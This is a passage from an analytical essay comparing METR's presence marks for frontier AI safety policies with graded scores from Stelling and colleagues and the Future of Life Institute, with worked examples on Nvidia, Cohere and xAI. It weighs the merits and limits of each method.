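| Accountability | Risk governance as a whole | ✓ 25% | ✓ 21% | ✓ 16% | ✓ 23% | ✓ 7% |

Updating has no close counterpart, although the checklist for risk culture mentions it.

Marks and scores agree completely on two elements, across all twelve companies and not only these five. All seven companies with METR's mark for elicitation score at least 25 per cent on the nearest criterion, and all five without it score zero. For capability thresholds, the nine companies with the mark score at least 25 per cent, and the other three score 10 per cent. Two groups using different methods divided the companies the same way, which is good evidence that METR's missing marks for these elements reflect real gaps.

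The agreement on thresholds includes xAI, whose mark is doubtful under METR's own definition. But the study uses a broader criterion, under which any measurable sign that risk may be too high counts, so limits on a model's behaviour can qualify.

METR's marks look most generous on evaluation frequency. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon have the mark but score zero on a criterion for regular repeat testing, and Google DeepMind scores 10 per cent. The zero scores for Meta and Amazon fit the passages METR quotes from their policies, which set no interval between evaluations.

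Policies that get the same tick differ most on security. Amazon describes its security over nearly three pages and names the encryption standards it uses. xAI claims to have "implemented appropriate information security standards" but, according to Stelling and colleagues, gives no detail of the measures. The study separately scores the level of protection a company aims for, and xAI gets 25 per cent on that criterion, so a reader can see that xAI has a goal but hasn't explained how it meets it.

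### A worked example: Nvidia and Cohere

Nvidia has five marks and Cohere has four, but Nvidia's score is twice Cohere's. The four dimensions count equally, so each one's contribution to the gap is a quarter of the difference between the companies' scores on that dimension.

| Dimension | Nvidia | Cohere | Share of the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 14% | 7% | 1.75 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 11% | 5% | 1.5 |
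| Risk treatment | 14% | 12% | 0.5 |
| Risk governance | 23% | 7% | 4 |
| **Total** | **16%** | **8%** | **7.75** |

More than half of the gap is in governance, where METR gives both companies the same accountability mark. The next table lists the governance criteria on which the companies' scores differ by at least 25 points.

| Criterion | Nvidia | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures for raising the alarm in an incident | 75% | 0% |
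| A system for tracking risks | 75% | 10% |
| Risk culture | 75% | 10% |
| People who can challenge management | 50% | 0% |
| A central team for managing risk | 50% | 0% |
| Someone responsible for each risk | 50% | 10% |
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | 50% | 10% |
| Public description of how it governs risk | 50% | 10% |
| Sharing information with other companies and governments | 50% | 25% |
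| A committee that advises management | 25% | 0% |
| Public reporting of its risks | 10% | 50% |
| A senior risk officer | 0% | 25% |
| External auditors | 0% | 25% |

Nvidia promises regular safety drills, keeps a central record of possible hazards and interviews its engineers about early signs of risk. Cohere does better than Nvidia at reporting its risks publicly, but has little comparable to Nvidia's other measures. It gets some credit for delegating decisions to its Chief Scientist and for hiring outsiders to try to break into its systems.

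Nvidia has only one mark that Cohere lacks, for halting development. On the study's pausing criterion, Nvidia scores 25 per cent and Cohere zero. That criterion makes up 3.25 per cent of the total, so it accounts for only about 0.8 of the 7.75 points. Without that disputed mark, the companies would have four marks each, and Nvidia would still score almost twice as much as Cohere in the study.

This doesn't mean Nvidia would be twice as good at containing a dangerous model. The two companies have the same scores for thresholds described in words (10 per cent), elicitation (zero) and evaluation frequency (zero). Drills and a healthy risk culture are useful, but Nvidia can't use them to determine when a model has become too dangerous to release. In an average, strong governance can make up for missing thresholds. METR's table lists the elements separately, so the gaps stay visible.

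### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index grades nine companies in six areas, only one of which is safety frameworks. Seven experts graded each company in each area and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. The Institute publishes the average of their grades but keeps the individual grades confidential.

xAI is the only one of the five companies in the index. It received a D for safety frameworks and an F overall, down from an overall D in the winter 2025 edition. It fell from fourth place to seventh.

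For safety frameworks, Anthropic received B-, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C and Meta C-. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral AI received F. None of the last four has published a full framework, and the Institute says the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect Chinese regulation. xAI, which has a published policy and six marks in METR's table, is only one step above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which the table would leave out.

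The Institute's main criticism is that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits, and some don't make clear who has the authority to decide. The Institute also finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

The Institute criticises xAI more specifically, for having no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so it was probably judging xAI's December 2025 framework. That framework kept nearly all the wording that METR had marked, in the August version, as a condition for halting deployment. Stelling and colleagues, reading much the same text, gave xAI 50 per cent for its policy on pausing, the joint highest score.

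### The case for presence marks

METR supports each mark with a quotation, so readers can check the marks themselves. If a reader thinks Nvidia's sentence about pausing is too vague to count, they can reject that mark and keep the others. They can't reject part of an expert panel's averaged grade in this way.

Stelling and colleagues also publish quotations and reasons for their scores, which shows that grading can be transparent. But their reasons and suggestions run to more than 100,000 words, and few readers will check them.

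METR also makes fewer judgements. Checking twelve companies for nine elements takes 108 decisions, each with two possible answers. The study grades twelve companies on 65 criteria, which takes 780 decisions with seven possible answers each. More decisions allow more detail but also more mistakes, and two of the study's results for xAI look wrong.

xAI scored 50 per cent on pausing, twice Microsoft's score. But xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which Stelling and colleagues call heavily hedged, while Microsoft promised that it "will pause". The researchers criticise Microsoft's trigger as vague, but xAI's, a risk that is "material and unjustifiable", is no clearer. Under the study's own rule on discretionary language, Microsoft should have scored at least as high as xAI.

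Stelling and colleagues conclude that no company specifies a measurable standard for its safeguards, and they give xAI a score of zero. But xAI's limit of 1 in 20 on restricted questions was such a standard, even if it had weaknesses. The study's glossary lists a similar measure, the percentage of harmful requests refused, as an example.

METR also makes no claim about which policy is best. It cautions that each policy "reflects a distinct approach to AI risk management" and notes, for example, that xAI and Magic rely much more on numerical benchmarks than most companies do. METR hopes that easier access to the policies through its index will enable more "dialogue, comparison, and critique". It didn't design the table for ranking companies by their number of marks.

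Graded rankings can also give a false sense of precision. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute grades Google DeepMind's framework higher. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues explain that the other two also use evidence such as safety research and model cards, so the assessments complement each other. That is reasonable, but a reader who sees only one ranking could easily take its order as settled.

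There is also a practical argument for simple marks. Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, noted in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that large differences between the policies make it hard to check one against another. Until companies agree on common measures, readers may be able to compare with confidence only whether each policy covers a subject.

### The case against

The main problem is that a mark doesn't show how strong a policy is on an element. Amazon's three pages on security and Nvidia's one sentence each get a tick. Eleven of the twelve companies cover weight security, and the study's scores for those eleven range from 0 to 74 per cent, but a reader who saw only the marks could reasonably conclude that the industry has mostly dealt with theft.

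A policy's total marks can also rise when parts of it get weaker. When xAI replaced its draft in August 2025, its total in METR's table rose from five to six. Stelling and colleagues lowered several of xAI's scores for the same revision, including those for outside checks and for handling incidents, because xAI had dropped a commitment to external testing and changed "would" to "may". Both results are defensible because xAI had added real limits on deployment, which METR's marks reflected, but had weakened other promises in ways that the marks couldn't show.

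Google DeepMind kept all nine marks when it moved from version 2.0 of its framework to version 3.0, even though two changes made it harder to hold the company to the policy. In version 2.0, one threshold for AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, while version 3.0 refers only to substantial acceleration from historical rates. Version 3.0 also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

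METR's list has a further limit because it comes from what three early policies had in common. It can show that a later company lacks something those three had, but not that all of them lacked something important. Critics had already found the early policies too vague, too narrow and too hard to verify, according to Pistillo. Stelling and colleagues find two gaps across the whole industry that none of METR's elements covers:

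- **Unknown risks.** No company scores above 10 per cent for looking for kinds of risk that it hasn't already listed. OpenAI's first framework had a dedicated programme for this, which the company later removed without losing a mark.
- **Risk tolerance.** No company states the most harm it would accept and how likely that harm could be. xAI comes closer than most by describing an outcome to avoid, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but gives no probability.

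Without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't tell whether a capability threshold is low enough.

The list also fits some companies badly, such as Cohere, whose policy is mainly about risks to its business customers. In METR's table, a company that has considered capability thresholds and rejected them looks the same as one that never considered them. Cohere would do better on a list written for business suppliers, which might cover whether customers can test a model before using it, or who monitors a private deployment.

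The graded study also judges Cohere against criteria designed for catastrophic risks, so grading doesn't solve this problem. But the study does record why Cohere leaves out some severe risks. Stelling and colleagues criticise the company for not explaining what evidence would change its mind, and this criticism is more useful to Cohere than five blank spaces. However, Cohere's top score for prioritising risks adds less than half a point to its total.

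Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores share the basic weakness of METR's marks. The scores measure whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company can score well for a threshold that is set too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores also don't measure whether companies keep their promises. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results.
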